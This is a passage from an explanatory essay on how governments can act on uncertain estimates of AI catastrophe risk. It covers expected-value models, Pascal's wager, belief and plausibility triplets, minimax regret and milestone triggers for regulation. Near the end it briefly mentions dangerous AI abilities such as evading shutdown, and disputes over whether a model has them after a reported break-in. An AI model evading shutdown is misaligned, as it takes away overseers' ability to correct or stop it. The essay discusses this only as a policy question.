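Jones finds that society should spend 15.8% of GDP on safety every year for a decade, which would lower the risk from 1% to 0.67%. For comparison, Lashkari puts all current US investment in AI at about 1% of GDP. The result depends heavily on the assumed probability:

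| Risk with no spending | Best annual spending, share of GDP |
|---|---|
| 2% | 23.2% |
| 1% | 15.8% |
| 0.5% | 8.3% |
| 0.1% | 0% |

These figures, from the March 2025 version of the paper, seem too high even on all of Jones's assumptions. The following check is not his. GDP per person is about $85,000, so 15.8% of it for ten years comes to $134,000. That spending lowers each person's chance of dying in the catastrophe by a third of a percentage point, which works out at about $40 million per life saved. In the model, a life is worth only about $7.5 million by the time the risk arrives.

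The likely explanation is that the model treats ten years of spending as though it cost people only one year's consumption. In the model as written, some spending is worthwhile whenever the initial risk is above about 0.24%. Counting the cost for all ten years raises that threshold to about 2.4%, and the best amount to spend in the main case becomes zero. The median AI expert in the 2022 tournament put the chance of extinction from AI by 2050 at 1.1%, between the two thresholds.

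Jones's simpler calculation doesn't have this problem. Paying $100,000 over 20 years to remove a 1% risk completely comes to $5,000 a year, or roughly 6% of GDP. Removing only a third of the risk would be worth at most about 2% of GDP, which would still be a huge increase in safety spending.

Because his inputs are uncertain, Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different values. Recommended spending averaged 8.1% of GDP, though it was zero in a third of the simulations. When he raised the highest possible risk from 2% to 10%, the average rose to 20.7%. The simulations share the problem with costs, and they also favour spending because Jones treats every risk between 0% and 2% as equally likely, which leaves only a 5% chance that the risk is below 0.1%. The median superforecaster's estimate for 2050 was 0.03%. In an interview with Gilson (2026), Jones said that he couldn't name the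 exact right amount to spend.

He takes for granted that someone will build advanced AI. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) ask whether anyone should. They imagine a planner choosing between ordinary growth and an AI that will either kill everyone immediately or make the economy grow by 30% a year, and ask how large a chance of extinction the planner should accept.

With a discount rate of 3%, the answer depends almost entirely on how much people gain from becoming richer, which economists describe with the coefficient of relative risk aversion. If the coefficient is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to a person's wellbeing, and the planner should accept a risk of up to 45%. If it is 1.5, which Growiec and Prettner consider realistic, extra wealth can never raise wellbeing above a certain ceiling, and the planner should accept a risk of at most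 0.28%. (One sentence in the paper gives 0.0028%, but the table beside it supports 0.28%.) If it is 2, the limit is about 1 in 87,000.

Two officials who agree that the risk is 5% could therefore reach opposite decisions if one thinks enormous wealth would benefit people much more than the other does. The range from 45% to 1 in 87,000 is wider than the gap between estimates in most disputes about p(doom). Growiec and Prettner conclude that the world invests far too little in safety, but their results show that agreeing on a probability wouldn't settle whether to build the technology.

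The benefits may include longer lives as well as higher incomes. In a 2024 paper, Jones found that fairly large risks could be worth taking if AI reduced deaths from other causes, because going without AI would then also mean more deaths. The forum post *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, which summarises and extends that paper, adds that the case for accepting a high risk is weaker if the economy can grow without advanced AI, because people who wait would still become richer, only more slowly.

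### Pascal's wager

The seventeenth-century mathematician Blaise Pascal argued that a person should believe in God even if she thinks God probably doesn't exist, because belief requires little sacrifice and the possible reward is infinite. Narayanan and Kapoor see the same reasoning in the argument that preventing extinction should always come first because of the future generations at stake.

Narayanan and Kapoor think the problem remains even if we count only people alive today. By the arithmetic above, removing a 1% risk to all Americans is worth $48 trillion, or more than a year and a half of US GDP. A government that believed this figure might consider halting AI development, which they think would be extremely unwise on such weak evidence.

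People who defend expected value reply that Pascal's mistake was to use an infinite reward. With an infinite reward, a one in a trillion chance leads to the same decision as a 50% chance, and the chance that some other god punishes believers counts just as much. With finite values, the probability affects the decision, and a policy can fail the expected value test, as the trillion-dollar policy did at 0.38%. It is also normal to act on small probabilities, since nobody would run a nuclear reactor with a part that had a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing catastrophically each day.

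In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley want governments to leave the distant future out of the calculation. They think ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies much more spending on nuclear war, pandemics and AI. They also think the argument from future generations is too demanding for a democracy, because it would require people today to make extreme sacrifices for even a small reduction in risk. Leaving out the distant future is a good answer to the charge of copying Pascal, but it doesn't address Narayanan and Kapoor's complaint about where the 1% comes from.

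### Thorstad's criticism

The philosopher David Thorstad objects to how some people obtain their probabilities when the stakes are enormous. He mainly disputes the claim that humanity has a vast future to lose. If the risk of extinction stayed at 20% in every century, eliminating this century's risk would add only about one century to humanity's expected lifespan. The future is vast only if the danger is high now and later falls to almost nothing, a claim philosophers call the time of perils hypothesis.

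Thorstad thinks the case for this hypothesis is weak. Richard Chappell replied that the hypothesis can dominate the calculation even if it is unlikely. Suppose survival is worth one unit if the risk stays high and a million units if the risk falls. A 1% chance that it falls makes survival worth about 10,000 units on average. If the $4.8 quadrillion represents one unit, the break-even probability for the $100 billion policy drops from 0.21% to about 1 in 5 million.

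That 1% has a very large effect, even though someone can simply write it down. Thorstad complains that people assign such "nontrivial" probabilities to bold and implausible claims without new evidence for them. He thinks they should have to argue for the probability at length.

Chappell answers that he offered the 1% only to illustrate how expected value works, and that showing that a hypothesis is unlikely isn't enough to dismiss it. He also rejects the idea that only one side has to justify its starting point. Thorstad can give the hypothesis a negligible probability only if he is very confident about what people won't achieve over many centuries, and Chappell finds that confidence implausible. In his view, someone who refuses to give any probability ends up treating the probability as zero.

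A participant in their discussion explained why guessing is so risky here. In the example, seven-year-olds are asked how gravity weakens with distance and must choose an exponent of −2 (the correct answer), −20 or −200. If 60% choose −2 and the rest divide equally between the wrong answers, the average is about −45. The most extreme option dominates the average because the children had no reason to give it a tiny weight. Similarly, if someone gives every hypothesis a probability of at least 1%, the one with the highest stakes will always determine the decision.

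Chappell accepts that an absurdly large promised payoff is often a reason to give it a correspondingly tiny probability, but he doesn't think humanity's long-term survival is absurd. So he and Thorstad disagree about a prior, and they can't use the expected-value formula to choose the right one.

### The order to strike

titotal tests the method on a decision with terrible costs. Every country except the United States has signed a treaty against giant AI data centres. The Americans build one anyway, to cure cancer, and threaten nuclear war if anyone attacks it. A man called Charlie must decide whether to bomb it. He is 99% sure that the fear of AI is nonsense, but gives a 1% chance to the argument that this data centre will kill everyone. titotal thinks expected value would tell Charlie to attack, as long as a nuclear war probably wouldn't cause extinction, and that he would be crazy to do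 it.

A defender can reply that the calculation leaves out most of the harm. A 1% chance of losing 8.3 billion people amounts to 83 million expected deaths. If a nuclear war would kill a billion people, attacking causes more expected deaths than it prevents once it has more than an 8.3% chance of starting one, and the Americans have said they will respond with nuclear weapons. The attack also wouldn't remove the whole danger if the Americans could rebuild elsewhere. If it removed a tenth of the danger, any chance of war above 0.83% would be enough to rule it out.

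This reply works for someone who counts only people alive today. If trillions of future people count too, the billion deaths hardly matter compared with extinction. Suppose the attack has a 20% chance of starting a war, and the war has a 1% chance of ending humanity. The attack would then add 0.2 percentage points to the risk of extinction, so Charlie should attack if doing so would remove the full 1% risk from the data centre.

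Some defenders would accept that conclusion. Eighty-three million is roughly the number of people who died in the Second World War, and if the 1% were as well supported as astronomers' 3.1% for asteroid 2024 YR4, refusing to consider an attack would look reckless. But Charlie's 1% is only his credence in an argument he almost entirely rejects. By expected value, he should do the same thing in both cases, though most people would want much better evidence before they dropped the bomb.

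## Advising governments without a single probability

An official who wants to treat Charlie's 1% differently from an astronomer's needs more than the number. She can ask experts how much they know, or use a decision rule that doesn't need an agreed probability.

### Belief and Plausibility

Lohn illustrates the gap between knowledge and probability with a six-sided die. You have seen only three of its sides. One has a star, two are blank, and the other three could be either. He gives three reasonable answers to the question of how strongly to expect a star:

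- Belief is 1/6, or 17%, because you know that one side in six has a star. It measures the weight of evidence for a claim.
- Plausibility is 4/6, or 67%, because you know that two sides are blank, so at most four could have stars. It is what remains after subtracting the evidence against the claim.
- Probability is 1/3, or 33%, if you assume that the hidden sides resemble the ones you have seen.

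The gap between Belief and Plausibility comes from the three hidden sides. If you turned them over, all three answers would be the same.

For AI risk, Lohn wants experts to divide their view into certainty that a catastrophe will happen (*C*), certainty that it won't (*N*) and ignorance (*I*), which add up to 1. He writes this as a triplet, [*C*, *N*, *I*]. The die's triplet is [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]. Belief is *C*, Plausibility is *C* + *I*, and probability is *C*/(*C* + *N*). Two experts with very different triplets can therefore state the same p(doom):

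| Triplet | Belief | Probability | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| [0.25, 0.75, 0] | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] | 0.1% | 25% | 99.7% |

The expert in the top row thinks she has all the relevant evidence, so more research wouldn't change her answer. An official who trusts her only has to decide whether a policy is worthwhile if the probability is 25%. The expert in the bottom row has almost no evidence either way, so an official who hears his 25% should probably fund research before doing anything drastic. Alexander doesn't think a probability needs to show how much its author knows, but the official still needs to find that out.

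Lohn also shows that a sceptic at 0.1% and a worried person at 25% could agree completely about the evidence for catastrophe and disagree only about the evidence against it and how much they don't know. The sceptic's triplet might be [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] and the worried person's [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998]. The 2023 study didn't ask its participants for triplets, but Lohn doubts that this describes its two camps, because the concerned participants were impressed by how more intelligent species had wiped out others, which is an argument for catastrophe.

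An analyst can't recover a triplet from a p(doom) alone, and the formula for probability makes this harder because it is only one way to fill in what an expert doesn't know. Someone who thought each hidden side of the die had an even chance of a star would answer 1/6 + 3/12, or 42%, instead of 33%. By the same reasoning, the expert in the bottom row would say about 50% instead of 25%.

### Combining two experts

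In one of Lohn's examples, expert A is 15% certain of catastrophe and expert B is 20% certain. Suppose that neither admits any ignorance, so their triplets are [0.15, 0.85, 0] and [0.2, 0.8, 0]. Multiplying them gives:

- both right about a catastrophe: 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.03
- both right about no catastrophe: 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68
- conflict: 0.15 × 0.8 + 0.85 × 0.2 = 0.29

Yager's rule counts the conflict as ignorance, which gives [0.03, 0.68, 0.29], with a Belief of 3% and a Plausibility of 32%. Dempster's rule discards the conflict and divides the other two numbers by 0.71 so that they add up to 1. This gives [0.042, 0.958, 0], so Belief and Plausibility are both 4.2%.

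If A and B had instead meant that they were ignorant about the rest, their triplets would be [0.15, 0, 0.85] and [0.2, 0, 0.8]. Both rules would then give a Belief of 32% and a Plausibility of 100%. The same "15%" and "20%" can therefore produce a combined Belief of 3%, 4.2% or 32%.

Dempster's rule gives 4.2%, which is lower than either expert's figure. When nobody admits ignorance, the rule matches Bayes' rule for two experts who started at 50% and then found independent evidence. On that assumption, each of them has found reasons to think a catastrophe less likely. If they had both started at 1% and reached the same figures, their evidence would make a catastrophe more likely, and Bayes' rule would give about 81%. (This comparison is not Lohn's.) So the method still leaves the problem of choosing a prior.

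AI experts also read many of the same papers, so their evidence isn't independent. When evidence overlaps, Lohn recommends logarithmic pooling, which works more like an average and would give about 17% here.

Lohn acknowledges that no rule for combining evidence is always best and that some produce paradoxes. In an example from the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh, one doctor is 99% sure that a patient has meningitis, another is 99% sure that he has concussion, and each gives a 1% chance to a brain tumour. Dempster's rule makes the tumour certain, because it is the only diagnosis that both doctors allow. Lohn also accepts that experts would be guessing their triplets much as they guess probabilities, with less practice. He mainly wants clearer communication. He recommends that officials keep asking for a probability, then ask how strong the evidence is that the catastrophe will happen and how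 strong the evidence is that it won't. Those questions are useful even if nobody combines the answers.

But Plausibility alone is a poor basis for action, because any claim that nobody can refute has a high Plausibility. titotal's cosmologist, who had no idea whether someone would shut down our simulated universe, would have to put the Plausibility of shutdown near 100%. Lohn expects ignorance about AI to produce alarmingly high figures too, which might motivate stronger policies.

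### How firm an estimate is

National security officials have faced a similar problem for decades. Friedman and Zeckhauser, in *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision-Making* (2018), suggest that analysts keep the probability but report three other things beside it:

- how reliable the evidence is, meaning how far the estimate rests on facts about the case and not on the analyst's prior;
- how widely reasonable people could disagree about the estimate;
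- how much the estimate could change if analysts kept studying the question for as long as the decision allows.

Two decisions by American presidents show why the last of these matters. In 2007 intelligence analysts were virtually certain that a building at al-Kibar in Syria was a military nuclear reactor. The CIA's director, Michael Hayden, told President Bush he had only "low confidence" that it was linked to a weapons programme, because he couldn't find the programme's other parts. The reactor was years away from producing material for a bomb and there were still ways to learn more, so Bush decided not to attack.

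In 2011 President Obama's advisers disagreed about how likely it was that Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. The head of the CIA's bin Laden team said 95%, while the agency's deputy director said 60%. The agencies had run out of useful ways to investigate, and the people in the compound might leave, so Obama ordered a raid.

Friedman and Zeckhauser tested whether officials use these distinctions by presenting three invented decisions to 223 officials at the National War College. In one, analysts thought there was a 60% or 75% chance that hostages were in a certain building. The researchers randomly varied this figure and the descriptions of the evidence, how far the analysts disagreed and the prospects for learning more. Each description changed some of the officials' judgements. On a seven-point scale, their average support for gathering more information was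 4.3 when the analysts agreed and didn't expect to learn much, 5.0 when the analysts disagreed, and 5.2 when the analysts agreed but expected that further study could change their estimate.

Untrained people could also tell the ideas apart. When 1,000 online respondents made political forecasts and rated their confidence in all three ways, they gave the same rating for all three only 17% of the time. A survey can't reproduce the pressure of a real crisis, but these results suggest that officials could understand a p(doom) with three short notes attached.

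Narayanan and Kapoor write in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that forecasts of extinction do badly on two tests, the strength of the evidence and the range of reasonable opinion. The remaining test is whether more study would soon improve the estimate. In the 2023 study, learning the answer to any single question about events before 2030 would not have brought the sceptics and the concerned much closer. If the estimate is unlikely to improve soon, an official can't justify delay by saying she will know much more in a few years.

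### Policies that pay at every estimate

Suppose the official gives up on finding the right probability and works with a range. In *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, Dominitz and Manski (2025) explain that the standard first step in decision theory is to reject any option if another does at least as well in every possible case and better in some. After that, there are usually several reasonable ways to choose among the remaining options, but no single best one. Dominitz and Manski are wary of settling the choice by inventing a prior with little basis, which they consider a form of "incredible certitude".

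A range of estimates is sometimes enough to decide on a policy. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, imagines a regulation that costs $100 million and has benefits somewhere between $150 million and $5 billion. Nobody can say which figure is most likely, but the regulation should go ahead because even the lowest benefit exceeds the cost.

A law that makes AI companies report dangerous incidents might pass the same test. Suppose, with invented figures, that it costs $1 billion, saves $2 billion by helping companies fix ordinary faults, and removes 0.1% of the risk of catastrophe. A long pause in AI development costs $5 trillion and removes 10% of the risk. If losing every American counts as a loss of $4.8 quadrillion, as in the earlier examples, the expected gains compared with doing nothing are:

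| Chance of catastrophe | Incident reporting | Pause |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | +$1 billion | −$5 trillion |
| 0.38% | +$19 billion | −$3.2 trillion |
| 3% | +$145 billion | +$9.4 trillion |
| 10% | +$481 billion | +$43 trillion |

Incident reporting beats doing nothing in every row, so the official can adopt it without deciding whose p(doom) is right. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies of this kind, which are "compatible with a range of possible estimates". That result depends on the assumed savings on ordinary faults. Without them, reporting would lose money whenever the chance of catastrophe was below about 0.02%. It could also backfire if companies stopped looking for incidents they would have to report.

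AEI's *Regulating artificial intelligence in a world of uncertainty* recommends rules for particular uses of AI and ways to redress harm after it occurs. Redress suits faulty medical software, because the patient can sue, but it offers nothing against extinction, which would leave nobody to compensate.

A policy that helps at every level of risk may be far too weak if the risk is high. At a 10% risk, the pause is worth about 90 times as much as the reporting law. The official can adopt the law today, but she still has to decide about the pause, and the right choice differs between rows of the table.

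### The worst case and the worst regret

Tokson recommends choosing the policy with the best worst case, a rule called maximin, and thinks the rule supports regulating AI. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner gives an example. Option A will either pay you $100 or get you shot, and option B will either pay you $50 or get you a slap on the wrist. If you know nothing about the probabilities, B looks much wiser.

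Gardiner relies on three conditions from the philosopher John Rawls: the chooser can't assign probabilities, cares little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees, and would find the worst outcome of the other options unacceptable. Sunstein thinks real policies rarely meet the second condition. Eliminating the worst case for AI would mean giving up extraordinary benefits to health, income and safety. When the cautious option means giving up almost nothing, people hardly need a rule to choose it.

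Applying maximin to a pause raises another difficulty. In the example, the pause removes only a tenth of the risk, so the worst case is extinction with or without it. To prefer the pause, the official has to compare how likely extinction is under each policy. If she then assumes the worst about the probability too, she will always act on the highest estimate in her range, and would have to pause AI whenever that estimate is above about 1%, even if every other estimate is close to zero.

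Minimax regret also takes into account the harm of being too cautious. An option's regret in a given scenario is how much worse it does than the best option for that scenario. The official finds the largest regret each option could cause and picks the option with the smallest. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) lists possible regrets for a treaty halting development of the most advanced AI. If governments wrongly refuse to sign, humanity dies. If they wrongly halt, they lose economic, scientific and medical benefits, and may fall behind countries that ignore the treaty.

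In the invented example, suppose the official has adopted the reporting law and thinks the chance of catastrophe is somewhere between 0% and 3%. The regrets are:

| Option | If the chance is 0% | If the chance is 3% | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting only | $0 | $9.4 trillion | $9.4 trillion |
| Reporting and a pause | $5 trillion | $0 | $5 trillion |

The pause has the smaller worst regret, so she should choose it. If her range ended at 2%, the worst regret from not pausing would be only $4.6 trillion, so she should let development continue. Under maximin, she should still pause. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025), a review of models that combine climate and economics, likewise describes minimax regret as the less conservative rule.

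Climate economists have used minimax regret to choose policies when their models disagree. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) built 100 versions of such a model from published work and searched for the policy with the smallest worst-case regret across them. This favoured faster cuts in emissions. Clarke (2015) argues in *Climate policy decisions under uncertainty* that minimax regret can justify acting when the losses from doing nothing would be large compared with the cost of the policy. Supporters of a pause could make the same argument about AI.

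### Probability in disguise

These rules don't avoid judgements about probability as completely as they seem to. With two options and two cases, minimax regret always recommends the same choice as giving each case a 50% chance. In the example, the midpoint between 0% and 3% is 1.5%, above the pause's break-even probability of just over 1%. The midpoint between 0% and 2% is 1%, just below break-even. An official who used the rule to avoid naming a p(doom) would have acted as if hers were 1.5% with the first range or 1% with the second.

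The choice of range can therefore decide the policy, and one extreme estimate can outweigh all the others. If the official added the estimate of someone certain of doom, the worst regret from not pausing would rise to $475 trillion. She would then have to accept a pause even if it cost $200 trillion, several times the annual output of the United States. *Learning Against Nature* (2026), a mathematical paper on learning from ambiguous data, finds a related problem when people apply minimax regret to one decision at a time. The beliefs implied by the rule depend on the payoffs and often put all the probability on a single possibility.

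Gardiner rules out absurd cases by requiring threats to be realistic, but Sunstein points out that calling an outcome unrealistic is already a judgement about its probability. His example is from 1983, when the philosopher Jon Elster applied worst-case reasoning to nuclear power. Elster thought solar, wind and water power were too uncertain to be more than "interesting side options". Sunstein asks what probability was implicit in that judgement, which now looks badly out of date.

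Climate researchers can at least take their cases from published models. Nobody has a tested model of extinction by AI, so the official would have to choose her cases by judgement. *Model based policy analysis under deep uncertainty*, a forum post that recommends such methods for AI policy, concedes that this choice can be arbitrary and that wildly unrealistic worst cases would be counterproductive. It adds that researchers have developed more careful ways to select scenarios. Those methods might stop an official from choosing cases to suit herself, but she couldn't use them to determine whether 25% belongs in the range.

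A range is still easier to defend than a single number, and where the range ends hardly matters for the reporting law. But for the pause, the official has to defend the difference between 2% and 3%, which is the kind of dispute she was trying to avoid.

She also has to explain her choice to the public. A regret table can help, because it shows what each side fears losing. Dempster's rule would be much harder to explain to a company that had to stop work because of it. If an official reported a Plausibility of 99.7%, many people would think it meant humanity was almost certain to die.

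### Milestones that trigger action

A government can also decide now what it will do if a particular event happens, which could help people who disagree about p(doom) agree on a law. Suppose that inspecting AI companies would cost $20 billion and remove 1% of the risk. Inspections are then worthwhile if the chance of catastrophe is above about 0.04%. Hickman's sceptic, who puts the chance at one in a million, would vote against them. But an AI-enabled attack on the power grid would raise his estimate to one in a thousand, and inspections would then be worth $48 billion to him. He can therefore support a law today that starts inspections only after such an attack. The worried person would rather start at once, but she should prefer this law to none.

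The drawback is that the government acts only after the damage. Forecasts could let it act sooner. If hiring and training inspectors takes 18 months, a law could require the work to begin once forecasters estimate a 20% chance that AI systems will reach some dangerous ability within 18 months. Well-calibrated forecasters would then raise about four false alarms for every real one. That many false alarms would be tolerable if the response is to hire inspectors, but not if it is to halt an industry.

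For *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked people in May and June 2026 about financial losses from cybercrime and the chance that a major government restricts the release of an AI model. For many questions, it asked them to assume a particular speed of AI progress. Comparing the answers for different speeds gives officials some idea of how much risk rapid progress adds, which a single p(doom) can't do.

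Forecasts can also come too late. In the 2022 tournament, neither the experts nor the superforecasters gave AI a high enough chance of winning an Olympiad gold medal to set off a 20% trigger, although they would presumably have raised their estimates as the date approached.

The milestone is hard to define. Narayanan and Kapoor, who accept forecasts of this kind, noted in 2024 that more than 1,300 forecasters on Metaculus had together given a 96% chance to "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. In that question, parity meant performance on graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the 96% but thought it meant little for policy, since exam results don't even show whether AI can replace workers. If they had taken the phrase at face value, they would have wanted governments to make the safe arrival of AGI a global priority.

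AI systems' exam results are easy to check but only loosely related to how dangerous the systems are. Narayanan and Kapoor would prefer tests based on real work, or studies of how people do their jobs with AI's help. Direct measures of AI's effects, such as military spending on it, could be even more useful, but people would argue about what to count.

The abilities in the METR question, such as evading shutdown, are much closer to what people fear from AI, but whether a model has them is also much easier to dispute. If a law had tied a pause to these abilities, OpenAI could have argued after the Hugging Face break-in that the condition hadn't been met, and the company held much of the evidence.

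A government that uses such a trigger therefore has to name a judge in advance and decide what happens when the evidence is unclear. If a restriction applies only once the judge is sure that a system has the dangerous ability, companies benefit from withholding test results. They have a reason to share them if the restriction applies unless the judge is sure that the system lacks the ability.
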